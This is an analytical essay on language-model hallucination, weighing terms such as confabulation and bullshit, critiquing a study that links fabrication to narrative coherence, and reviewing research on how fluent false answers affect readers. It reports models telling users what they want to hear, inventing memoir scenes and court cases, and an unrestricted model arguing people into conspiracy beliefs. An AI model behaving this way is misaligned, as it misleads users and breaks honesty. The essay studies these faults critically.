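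Like a confabulating person, a language model can give a false date without intending to deceive, but it may not believe the date as the person does. Predicting the next token does not require a belief about the date, and philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. We also cannot assume that models never intend to deceive. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* sets aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, treating them as a separate mechanism.

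### Correction, memory and the self

When the interviewer questioned HW's first answer, he added a second false one that made the first fit. Kim and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, in which an early error can "snowball" as the model elaborates on it to keep the text coherent. The mechanism is clear in a model because the error becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words.

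Models can also agree with users too easily. Fisher (2024) notes that critics accuse them of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear even against the evidence. De Boer and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to explain why vaccines cause autism, a request with a false premise. FD, by contrast, insisted that her paralysed hand was pointing at the doctor's nose. But people can be suggestible too. Eyewitnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass that was never there.

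A suggestion can have a lasting effect on a person, as it did for the participants who reported an invented prank as real eight weeks later. A conversation with a model, however, usually doesn't change the model's parameters. The false answer and its correction stay in the text of that conversation, and a new conversation starts without them unless a memory feature has saved them or a developer later trains on the exchange. A user who corrects a model may therefore see the same mistake the next day.

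People with memory loss distort a past they lived through, like the woman who remembered a walk on the beach. De Boer and colleagues point out that models have no episodic memory, the memory of events one has experienced. Some products save facts about a user, but the user controls these notes, and they do not form part of a continuous life. When a model writes "as I said earlier", it refers only to earlier text. Because a model had no childhood, its inventions cannot preserve a memory of one, though they may contain fragments of other people's knowledge.

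Bortolotti's second premise, that explaining a choice supports a person's sense of being a competent agent, applies even less to language models. De Boer and colleagues hold that language models lack the kind of conscious self-model that such a sense requires. If they are right, a model gains nothing from appearing competent. Its developer may gain, because customers may prefer a product that always has an answer, but Bortolotti's argument concerns how speakers see themselves, not a company's reputation.

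### Whether "confabulation" is the right word

Researchers disagree on how to define these errors and what to call them. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. An earlier survey cited by Kim and colleagues found that about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

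Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to hide it. Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a visiting politician who declares that the people make the town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Fisher reports that Michael Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT's output "soft bullshit", which requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing.

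The main advantage of this description is that it also covers true answers. Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that a model is working as designed whether its answer is true or false, whereas "confabulation" suggests that something special happens when it is wrong. If true and false answers come from the same process, one correct answer is a poor reason to trust the next.

Fisher objects that a model without mental states may not count as a speaker, and so cannot be indifferent to what it says. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but nobody accuses the wind of neglecting the truth. She proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Under this definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how its developers built it.

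In Fisher's example, a prompt in October 2023 about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond led ChatGPT to produce a detailed story that included laughing onlookers and photographers. In November, its response to the same prompt was that it knew of no such incident. Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers, but two responses cannot establish that, since further training could have made a denial more likely without adding any check. Her definition is still useful because it turns an insult into a question about how a particular system works.

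A third account concerns the reader. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) starts from theories on which words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, follows social conventions or stands in the right causal relation to the world. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so their output would be literally meaningless. Yet people understand it and learn from it. Mallory argues that these people are either deluded on an enormous scale or engaged in make-believe, and he finds make-believe more plausible.

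Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that such programs cause delusion. Mallory instead compares the secretary to someone who cries at a character's death in the theatre. She had watched Weizenbaum write the program and could respond to its questions without believing that anyone had asked them.

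Make-believe can also produce knowledge. Someone who uses a pocket calculator treats the marks on its screen as an answer, although the calculator has no intention of answering. The user learns the sum because the marks reliably match correct arithmetic. The user pretends only that there is a speaker, and still needs the sum to be right. Mallory's account therefore does not excuse a model that gives a false birthday. Someone who asks for a date needs a true answer, unlike someone who asks for a story, even if both imagine a speaker. Mallory also accepts that some people really are deceived, such as those who argue with a bot online believing it is a person.

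In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They use conceptual metaphor theory, which studies how people understand one subject in terms of another, to argue that these comparisons with the human mind do not improve our understanding of chatbots' factual mistakes. In the version published in *Synthese* in 2026, they ask what we would lose by giving up such metaphors.

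Without the comparison to confabulation, we would lose some ideas for research. The comparison with memory loss led Kim and colleagues to ask whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to produce it, and the answer affects which remedy will work. But they could have described the same test plainly, as a search for errors that no rewording corrects. In a debate about usefulness, the word "confabulation" can also lead readers to assume that a model's errors bring the benefits Bortolotti finds in people's confabulations, before anyone has shown that they do.

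### Whether a model's false answer can be epistemically innocent

Epistemic innocence requires a gain in knowledge that could not be had in a less faulty way. In Bortolotti's examples, the person who confabulates also receives this benefit. When a language model makes something up, any gain in knowledge would usually go to the user instead. The model learns nothing from an invented birthday if its parameters stay the same, and its developer gains at most a better score or a satisfied customer.

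Landes says that we can learn from bullshit when the subject is within our "epistemic reach", meaning that we could find out the truth for ourselves with enough effort. He imagines a museum visitor who is bored by Monet's paintings of haystacks and, to sound clever, says that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. A friend studies the paintings and decides that the remark is right. When the visitor admits making it up, the friend keeps the insight, because it now rests on what the friend has seen. Similarly, a programmer can run a model's code to see whether it works, and a reader can judge whether a moral argument works.

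The first condition can therefore hold for some users. But the invented remark in Landes's example turned out to be true. A false answer can teach readers something only if they investigate and discover what is wrong, or find something else along the way. Many factual answers are harder to investigate. For example, someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday and has no records to consult learns nothing from a wrong date.

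The second condition is harder to meet because a model can often search for the answer, decline to answer or present its answer as a guess. Landes says that a reader can benefit even while knowing that the output is bullshit, so a warning would not remove the benefit. The museum visitor could have said "I'm making this up, but perhaps the village shows both stasis and change", and the friend could still have looked. The objection to such a hedge in people was that it weakens the speaker's sense of having acted for good reasons. This objection does not apply to a model if it has no such sense.

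Kim and colleagues' results suggest that when the instruction allowed "I don't know", a better answer was possible in roughly 96% of the cases where the answer was wrong. Of all the wrong answers under that instruction, 64% were semantic illusions, for which at least one attempt produced the right answer. For another 32%, at least one attempt expressed uncertainty.

This figure overstates what a user could have obtained in practice. A user does not know in advance which wording will work, and one "I don't know" among many attempts does not mean that the model would usually decline. That response may not reflect uncertainty either, since Moon found that small models can respond to the mere mention of abstaining. Kim and colleagues also counted a question as a semantic illusion if the model answered it correctly once and said "I don't know" on every other attempt, so their results do not show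 how many good answers the extra instruction would suppress.

Search also has limits. Giving the models outside information corrected only about a fifth of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often lacked the missing fact. But when a search fails, the model can still report that it found nothing.

A language model's alternatives to a false answer also depend on its developer. HW's brain damage limited what he could remember, and no interviewer could restore his memory by changing the question. A developer can add a search tool, reward abstention or allow "I don't know" in the instructions. If a model has no better answer available because its developer left out these options, that may explain the false answer, but the developer could have included them.

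The remaining 4% come closest to meeting the second condition, because on these questions the models were wrong in every attempt and never expressed uncertainty. They also give the user the fewest clues that anything is wrong. The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them, on average.

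## The argument that fabricated answers carry more narrative

Bortolotti defends confabulation because it may lead to knowledge. A different defence holds that fabrication helps people communicate. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, define confabulation as a narrative impulse. On their account, a speaker or model with too few details arranges what it has into a consistent story and invents plausible details to complete it. Their argument runs as follows:

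1. Hallucinated replies are more story-like than true ones.
2. More story-like replies are also more coherent.
3. Stories and coherence help people communicate and make sense of experience.
4. Hallucination therefore has potential value, and treating it only as a flaw could cost language models a useful ability.

Sui and colleagues conclude only that hallucination is a potential resource, and they accept that false answers are risky in fields such as law and medicine.

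### Scoring a reply for narrative

Sui and colleagues measured narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story, with a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories). It was trained on 502 Reddit posts and comments that Antoniak, Mire and colleagues labelled for *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (2023). They defined a story as a sequence of connected events involving at least one person, and two events can be enough. A student's account of starting in computer science and switching schools because the other subjects were more interesting counts as a story, but someone's account of ordering an Xbox and also buying an adapter does not, because the events are not meaningfully related. They found stories in 235 of the texts.

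The narrativity score is the classifier's estimated probability that a text contains a story, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the text is narrative, or that it tells a better story than a text scoring 0.52. Sui and colleagues' classifiers ranked a story above a non-story in 83% to 85% of pairs from Antoniak and colleagues' data. People also disagree about what makes a text a story. Antoniak and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement score of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Empirical Variability of Narrative Perceptions of Social Media Texts* (Mire, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that some features relevant to detecting a narrative are contentious.

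A bigger concern is that the Reddit texts were 100 to 500 tokens long, while the replies that Sui and colleagues scored were often only about 20, which leaves little room for a sequence of events. They chose the classifier that seemed to work best on dialogue and checked its output by hand. But Reddit users usually write in the first person, so the classifier may respond to "I" and a personal tone. For example, "I absolutely love to surf" could easily open a Reddit story, though it describes no sequence of events.

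### Three collections of replies

Sui and colleagues applied the classifier to three existing collections of conversations in which a speaker should base replies on supplied information. The first is *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), for which paid workers corrected unsupported replies in an older collection, Wizard of Wikipedia. The second, which Sui and colleagues call BEGIN, appears to be the about 2,400 replies that experts labelled for *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022). The third is the dialogue part of the benchmark *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), for which ChatGPT wrote false versions of 10,000 true replies.

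| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean narrativity, hallucinated | Mean narrativity, true | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and three older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on instruction | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

The standardised difference is the gap between the two means divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. For FaithDial, this is 0.102 / 0.181 = 0.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hallucinated reply would score higher than a randomly chosen true one about 65% of the time in FaithDial, 64% in BEGIN and 53% in HaluEval. Chance would give 50%.

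### Why people's replies score as hallucinations

FaithDial's figures describe people's answers. In one conversation, one person asks another, "Do you surf?" The other replies that they love it and that riding a wave is exhilarating, but the supplied text only defines surfing. Annotators labelled the answer a partial hallucination because the text did not support it, although the speaker may well have surfed.

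FaithDial labels answers this way because it is meant for training chatbots, which have no hobbies. Dziri and colleagues define a hallucination as anything the supplied text cannot verify, even if it is true, so opinions, feelings and personal experiences all count. In their expert audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, about half the hallucinations were of this kind. The gap in FaithDial therefore probably shows that people sound more like storytellers when they talk about themselves than when they paraphrase an encyclopedia. It is not evidence that false statements are more story-like than true ones.

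The "true" replies are also an odd comparison group. Sui and colleagues included every reply without a hallucination label, even generic ones such as "Sounds good" and uncooperative ones. An uncooperative reply matches the supplied text but ignores the other speaker. For example, a person who can't find a job asks what the other speaker does and gets a definition of marketing.

For FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues told workers to edit replies that were hallucinated, generic or uncooperative. The workers edited 21,447 replies, and Sui and colleagues analysed the original versions of 21,445, so these are almost certainly the same replies. If so, the comparison left out the roughly 3,900 replies that needed no editing, and the 2,852 "true" replies were mainly ones that the workers found vague or unhelpful. That would help explain why they contain little narrative.

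Sui and colleagues also compared the hallucinated replies with their corrected versions, which avoids this problem. The corrected versions generally scored lower, but the corrections removed personal stories. For example, in the edited surfing conversation, the speaker explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf.

BEGIN is better evidence about language models, because models generated roughly three-quarters of the replies. The researchers had trained these models on human conversations, and some imitated how people talk about themselves. GPT-2, for example, generated the claim that it had practised photography for more than 15 years. That is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and it does sound like the start of a story.

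However, the models differed in style as well as accuracy. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81% of GPT-2's replies were at least partly hallucinated, compared with only 36% of CTRL's, because CTRL's designers had trained it to avoid pronouns and stay close to the supplied text. True replies therefore come disproportionately from a model that rarely refers to itself. Sui and colleagues report averages across all the writers, so we cannot tell whether a given model's false replies were more story-like than its own true ones.

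A cleaner test could use the original BEGIN benchmark. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) collected about 12,000 model-written replies. They put generic replies in a separate category because "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" is less harmful than a misleading claim. Sui and colleagues' sorting counts an admission of ignorance as a true reply with very little narrative, so part of the gap they found may be the difference between giving an answer and abstaining.

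### False replies written to order

HaluEval pairs each true reply with a false one that ChatGPT wrote on instruction, not to fill a gap in its knowledge. Li and colleagues gave it the conversation, the relevant facts and the true reply, and told it to make the reply false. For 8,330 of the 10,000 replies, they told it to replace a name or other item with a very similar one. Their example changes only the director of *The Dark Knight*, from Christopher Nolan to Steven Spielberg. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each reply and then picked the more plausible one.

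Replacing one director with another doesn't make a reply more of a story, so the small difference in HaluEval is what we would expect. It may come from ChatGPT's style, since the true replies came from an older collection written by crowdworkers. The spread of the scores fits this explanation:

| HaluEval replies | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0.563 | 0.669 | 0.759 | 0.952 |
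| True | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.768 | 0.985 |

The false replies score higher at the bottom of the range and lower at the top. ChatGPT seems to have filled out the barest replies and made the most story-like ones less so. If fabrication itself added narrative, we would expect the false replies to score higher at the top as well.

HaluEval also contains answers that ChatGPT gave to 5,000 ordinary requests, without being told to make anything up. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the answers. Comparing these with the other 4,023 would test the claim more directly, but Sui and colleagues left out all 5,000 to use only dialogue.

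### How much narrativity predicts

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a hallucination label change with narrativity. The coefficient is 0.631, so going from the lowest possible narrativity score to the highest multiplies the odds by about 1.88 (e^0.631). Most replies differ in narrativity by much less than this. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the predicted probability of a hallucination label from 66.5% to 67.8%.

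According to the text, this regression covers FaithDial and BEGIN, which together have 23,842 replies. But the table lists 43,842 observations, which is the total when HaluEval's 20,000 replies are included. The fitted equation also matches all three collections. At their average narrativity, it predicts that 68% of replies are hallucinated, which is the actual share across the three. The share in FaithDial and BEGIN alone is 83%.

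Pooling the collections hides much of the difference within FaithDial, because HaluEval adds 10,000 true replies with high narrativity scores. FaithDial's own means and spreads imply a coefficient of about 2.8, so the published figure is too low for FaithDial. However, a higher figure would still reflect people talking about themselves.

In the pooled data, narrativity says almost nothing about whether a reply is hallucinated. One measure of fit, McFadden's pseudo R², compares the model's log likelihood with that of a model that ignores narrativity:

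1 − (27,397.6 / 27,454.2) ≈ 0.002.

The value would be 0 if narrativity did not help predict the labels and 1 if it predicted every label correctly. The result is still statistically significant because, with more than 40,000 replies, even a very weak association is unlikely to arise by chance.

### Narrative and coherence

Sui and colleagues measured coherence with DEAM, a classifier by Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022). Ghazarian and colleagues took conversations between people as coherent examples and made damaged copies of them. They converted each conversation into a graph of its meaning, altered the graph and turned it back into text. The alterations introduced contradictions, confused who a pronoun referred to, put in an unsuitable word, such as "listen" for "watch", or removed questions and details. The classifier learned to distinguish the originals from the copies, and its estimated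 probability that a conversation is coherent serves as the score.

DEAM outperformed earlier measures, but its scores correlated moderately with human ratings of coherence on one set of 125 conversations (0.47) and weakly on another of 2,200 (0.19). DEAM also does not check facts against outside knowledge, so a reply about Spielberg can score as well as one about Nolan.

DEAM's training may also favour replies that Sui and colleagues call narrative. Some of the damaged copies it was trained on had lost their details, so it should give lower scores to replies with little detail, which also tend to have low narrativity. Its coherent examples included conversations from TopicalChat, where Dziri and colleagues found full or partial hallucinations in 64% of the replies they sampled, and from PersonaChat, where workers chatted in the character of an assigned personality. Some of the conversation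 DEAM learned to treat as coherent was therefore unsupported personal talk.

Even so, the association between narrativity and coherence is very weak. Sui and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.372 from a beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. If the model takes its usual form, raising narrativity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises expected coherence from 0.650 to 0.658. The pseudo R² is 0.004. If this is the standard measure for beta regression, which is a squared correlation, the correlation is about 0.06.

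Sui and colleagues also make a stronger claim in the abstract, that hallucinated replies are more coherent than true ones, but they do not report the average coherence of either group. They show that hallucination correlates with narrativity and that narrativity correlates with coherence, but it doesn't follow that hallucination correlates with coherence. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third one only if their squares add up to more than 1, and these squares are a few thousandths. Sui and colleagues do acknowledge that they cannot say narrativity causes coherence.

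### What narrative theory supports

The claim that stories help people has much better support. Sui and colleagues cite the psychologist Jerome Bruner for the idea that people use narrative to persuade others, build an identity and negotiate social life. They also cite the communication scholar Walter Fisher, whose narrative paradigm holds that people communicate meaningfully mainly through stories and less through formal argument. For example, a doctor may explain the need to finish a course of antibiotics better by describing a patient who stopped too early and fell ill again than by quoting a relapse rate.

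Medicine provides some of the strongest examples. Telling the story of an illness can give patients a sense of control and help them rebuild an identity that the illness disrupted. Listening to it can help doctors see a whole person instead of a list of symptoms. Stories in ordinary online conversation may have similar benefits. *just like therapy!* (2022) found that about half of the posts it analysed from a postpartum depression forum contained a story and that users considered the stories beneficial.

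These benefits often depend on the story being true. A doctor learns about a patient from her story because the events happened to her. A mother who reads about someone's recovery may take comfort in knowing that another person went through the same thing and got better. If a model invented that person and presented the story as true, the mother's comfort would depend on a false belief. A story labelled as fiction might still console her, as a novel can, but that consolation would not depend on hallucination.

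Walter Fisher's theory explains why a false story can be effective. He proposed that people judge a story by its coherence (whether it is consistent with itself) and its fidelity (whether it fits what they already know of the world). Neither standard requires the story to be true. A hallucination can meet both because models learn to write what is plausible. Sui and colleagues cite studies on the persuasive power of stories, particularly about health, but that power helps listeners only when the message is right and otherwise harms them.

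Sui and colleagues also discuss theorists who think imagined worlds let readers explore what might have happened and better understand the real one. This is a good argument for fiction, but readers of fiction know the events are imagined. Sui and colleagues cite Grice for the point that people in a conversation work together to find coherence when it is not obvious, but his maxim of quality requires a cooperative speaker to try to be truthful.

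More narrative is also not always better. *Social Story Frames* (2025) analyses 6,140 stories from social media and reports that communities vary widely in why people tell stories and how others respond to them. Antoniak and colleagues found storytelling common in healthcare communities and much rarer in religious ones. Someone who asks a model for a train time probably does not want a story. Sui and colleagues ran no experiments with people, which they say are the only way to show whether users benefit more from story-like false answers than from plainer true ones.

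Narrative theory therefore supports both true stories and stories that everyone knows are invented. To use it to defend hallucination, Sui and colleagues would have to show that a model cannot tell stories well without also hallucinating.

### Whether storytelling and hallucination depend on the same mechanism

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested such a link most directly in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They searched three small open models for parts that were more active when the text was more story-like, then switched those parts off. They used a broader measure of narrativity than Sui and colleagues did, averaging ratings for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the setting.

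Liu and colleagues used the method to find 1,211 features in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for stories. Features are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model. Switching these off made the model worse at predicting text, and the damage grew with the text's narrativity (the correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for randomly chosen features). Switching off such features in Llama and another model, Gemma 2 2B, also made the text they wrote less story-like. It made them worse at choosing a story's ending than switching off random features did, but did not harm their answers to elementary science questions as much.

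If hallucination relies on the same parts, switching them off should also make false answers less likely. Liu and colleagues tested this on FaithDial, BEGIN and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got mixed results. This is weak evidence against a close link, because the models were small, many of the features seemed to track punctuation or grammar, and FaithDial's "hallucinations" include people's accounts of their own lives.

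The experiment also tests only one direction. Liu and colleagues removed storytelling and looked for an effect on hallucination, whereas Sui and colleagues worry that removing hallucination would damage storytelling. FaithDial has some evidence on that worry. Dziri and colleagues trained the T5 model on either the original replies or the corrected ones. Training on the corrected replies cut its hallucination rate from 56% to 23%, and raters found its faithful replies more engaging (2.33 against 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 4). On conversations from TopicalChat, however, a model trained on corrected replies scored lower for engagement than one trained on TopicalChat itself (2.20 against 2.56). The raters scored only faithful replies, and engagement is not the same as narrativity, but these results give little reason to think that reducing hallucination must make conversation dull.

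Narrative and fabrication could also go together because a request for a story encourages a model to invent. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares scenes in an AI-written autobiography with records of the real woman's life. The paper adopts the word "confabulation" from Sui and colleagues but treats confabulation as a fault to measure, and it observes that writing a first-person narrative invites invention. If so, narrativity might help predict where a model will hallucinate, which is useful for catching errors but doesn't make them valuable.

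### A narrower defence

Three of the four original authors later defended a more limited practice. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) starts from the work of Saidiya Hartman, who uses speculative storytelling to write about people left out of historical archives, such as enslaved women. Hartman keeps speculation separate from fact and ties it closely to the surviving evidence. The paper proposes that language models could help historians do this on a larger scale.

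To test the idea, they used a collection of Black writing that includes many documents never widely distributed. They built timelines for 156 little-known people, typically with six events each, then hid one event and asked models to reconstruct it from the rest. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to the hidden event's. GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7% correct using its best prompt. Prompts that explicitly encouraged hallucination reliably improved performance.

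The last result may not support the original argument, because the scoring measures how closely models' answers match what the documents record. An invented event that made a better story but did not match the record would count as wrong. The prompts may help simply because they get models to guess. Memorization may also account for some of GPT-5-chat's score, because Sui and colleagues could check for the documents only in the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model.

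Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities that fit the evidence, instead of asserting a single version as the truth. Historians who use such a system would know which event was missing and that the model had guessed it, and they could then look for documents that support one of the possibilities. Because the model doesn't present these possibilities as fact, they are not hallucinations, and they keep whatever value the story has.

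## What a fluent false answer does to its reader

Sui and colleagues ran no experiments with readers, but other researchers have measured how people respond to false information from a chatbot. Their results concern four effects that are easy to confuse: whether readers find an answer credible, are satisfied with it, are persuaded by it, and end up with a correct belief. These usually occur together when the answer is true, but a false answer can achieve the first three and leave the reader misinformed. In one experiment, a chatbot told people that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Someone who believed this may have been satisfied and persuaded, but was worse informed than before.

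### Credibility and satisfaction

A fluent style can make up for errors in how users rate a chatbot. In November 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands reported an experiment on chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*, in which they varied whether the chatbot wrote fluently and whether it made mistakes. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

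The comparison varies both style and accuracy, so equal ratings do not prove that readers missed the errors. Readers may have noticed some and forgiven them because the chatbot wrote well, or they may not have cared much about either errors or style. Either way, a fluent chatbot that made no mistakes should have done at least as well, so the result is evidence for the value of fluency, not of invention. A mistake about hobbits also does the reader very little harm, and people may judge an answer more strictly if they intend to act on it.

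The claim about ginger comes from an experiment on health advice, where mistakes matter more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one prompt from a prepared set and received incorrect information, in a reply whose style varied in how conversational it was. Those who got the highly conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that many people assume machines lack intuition and a human touch, and that a conversational style weakens this assumption and makes them less wary.

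Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the style. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm chatbot got people to agree with more of its incorrect answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that politeness had the opposite effect. Because warmth and politeness are similar, we should not conclude that friendly chatbots are generally more misleading.

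Confidence also has mixed effects. In a study of 24 people at Aalborg University in Denmark, participants rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source of information. But some lost trust in it when it sounded too sure of something it could not support, and one thought it honest of the chatbot to say "I'm not sure". Hedging therefore does seem to make a chatbot somewhat less credible, as defenders of confident answers would expect. However, a hedge should lower readers' trust when the answer is a guess.

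### How much readers notice

People can tell true answers from false ones to some extent. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: one true, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the obvious one was neon green, which space agencies had supposedly kept secret.

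The researchers showed 18 answers, six of each kind, to each of 419 people in the United States. About half saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Kind of answer | Mean accuracy rating without a warning | Mean accuracy rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
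| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

On average, participants put the three kinds in the right order. But they rated the subtle fabrications above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned toward accepting them. The warning made people slightly more discerning without making them distrust true answers, but they still rated the subtle fabrications above the midpoint.

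Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated its accuracy. The more fabrication an answer contained, the more dislikes and the fewer likes and shares it received. This is evidence against the idea that readers enjoy dramatic inventions for their own sake, because the obvious fabrications were often the most dramatic answers. Fabrication reduced sharing much less than it reduced likes (0.02 against 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no effect), so people were only slightly more reluctant to share false answers than true ones.

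These figures probably overstate how well people notice hallucinations in ordinary use. Participants knew they would judge accuracy repeatedly, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes. GPT-3.5 also wrote the false answers on instruction, and phrases such as "closely guarded secret" may have given some of them away in a way that an accidentally wrong date would not.

### Persuasion

A persuasive answer changes what its reader thinks, for better or worse. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* is a commentary on two studies in which people discussed politics with language models, one by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and one by Lin and colleagues. In the first study, 15% to 40% of the models' factual claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model. In both studies, false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

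A false claim had no advantage over a true one, but a model might still persuade more people by inventing claims. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that models are effective because they generate "dense streams of information". If the number of claims matters and their accuracy does not, a model that has run out of true claims can continue with false ones. According to LSE, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, could give powerful actors a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. Model size had little effect on persuasiveness.

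*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares persuasion toward and away from false beliefs more directly. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. With its safety restrictions removed, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it.

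Participants also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more positively. This is the best evidence here that a misleading answer can please people more than an accurate one. Fluency does not obviously explain the result, since the same model argued both sides. Perhaps people enjoy hearing support for a suspicion they already partly hold, or find a plot more exciting than the absence of one. But the model was arguing a case as instructed, not filling a gap in its knowledge, and the people who were most satisfied may have been those it misled.

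### An invented life story

A false story is especially hard to recognise when it fits things the reader knows to be true. Heather Renze, an early employee of the software company Evernote, had OpenAI models draft a book of 366 short first-person entries, one for each day of the year, each built around a memory and a lesson. The models received a template, a quotation for each day and two sample entries containing personal facts, but no detailed record of her life. Her study, *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, compares the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, her other writing and transcripts of her talks.

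| Result of the check | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record supports the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real people or setting, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the record to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

The record therefore did not support the scene on 354 days, or 96.7%. Only the 19 contradicted scenes are demonstrably false, since the others could be real events that nobody wrote down. The false details that recurred in the book included children Renze does not have and a car accident in adulthood (her real accident happened when she was a teenager).

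Most of the scenes that survived described well-documented facts about Renze's career, such as her joining Evernote as its eighth employee. The rest often placed an invented event in a real part of her life. A friend who knows that she worked at Evernote could easily believe an invented story set there because the office is familiar. Such scenes would do well on Walter Fisher's test of fidelity, which is whether a story fits what people already know.

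The study has some weaknesses. A language model made the original judgments, and Renze ruled on only four points herself. Two other models each checked 60 days, and they agreed with the original judgments 95% and 98% of the time on whether the scene had support. But when almost every day fails, raters will agree most of the time even if they judge carelessly. They agreed much less often on which of the four categories applied (63% and 82%), so the overall rate is more reliable than the breakdown by category. The book also covers only one life, and the models were asked for memories that nobody had given them.

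Newer models did no better with the same inputs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote 60 of the days, and the record supported none of their scenes. A second GPT-5.4 run added excerpts from Renze's writing and an instruction to use only supported material and state when information was missing. The record supported 10 of the 60 scenes from that run, leaving 83.3% unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may reflect appropriate caution, because an entry that contained no story would have no scene to confirm.

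When an entry has no true story behind it, Renze keeps the reflection and removes the scene. Readers who value the book for its lessons lose little, and the invented scenes were already misleading those who wanted to know what happened to her. She has not yet measured how readers respond to the edited entries.

A chatbot can also give people false memories of their own experiences. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) used simulated witness interviews to compare a control group with participants who answered misleading questions from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to what they said. If a participant accepted a false detail, the language model confirmed it and elaborated on it. According to the paper, this amplified false memories. Confirming false details had a similar effect in the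 forced confabulation experiments.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers and judges have a professional duty to check what they read, so invented citations show how false answers affect careful readers. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned them in 2023. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's observation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

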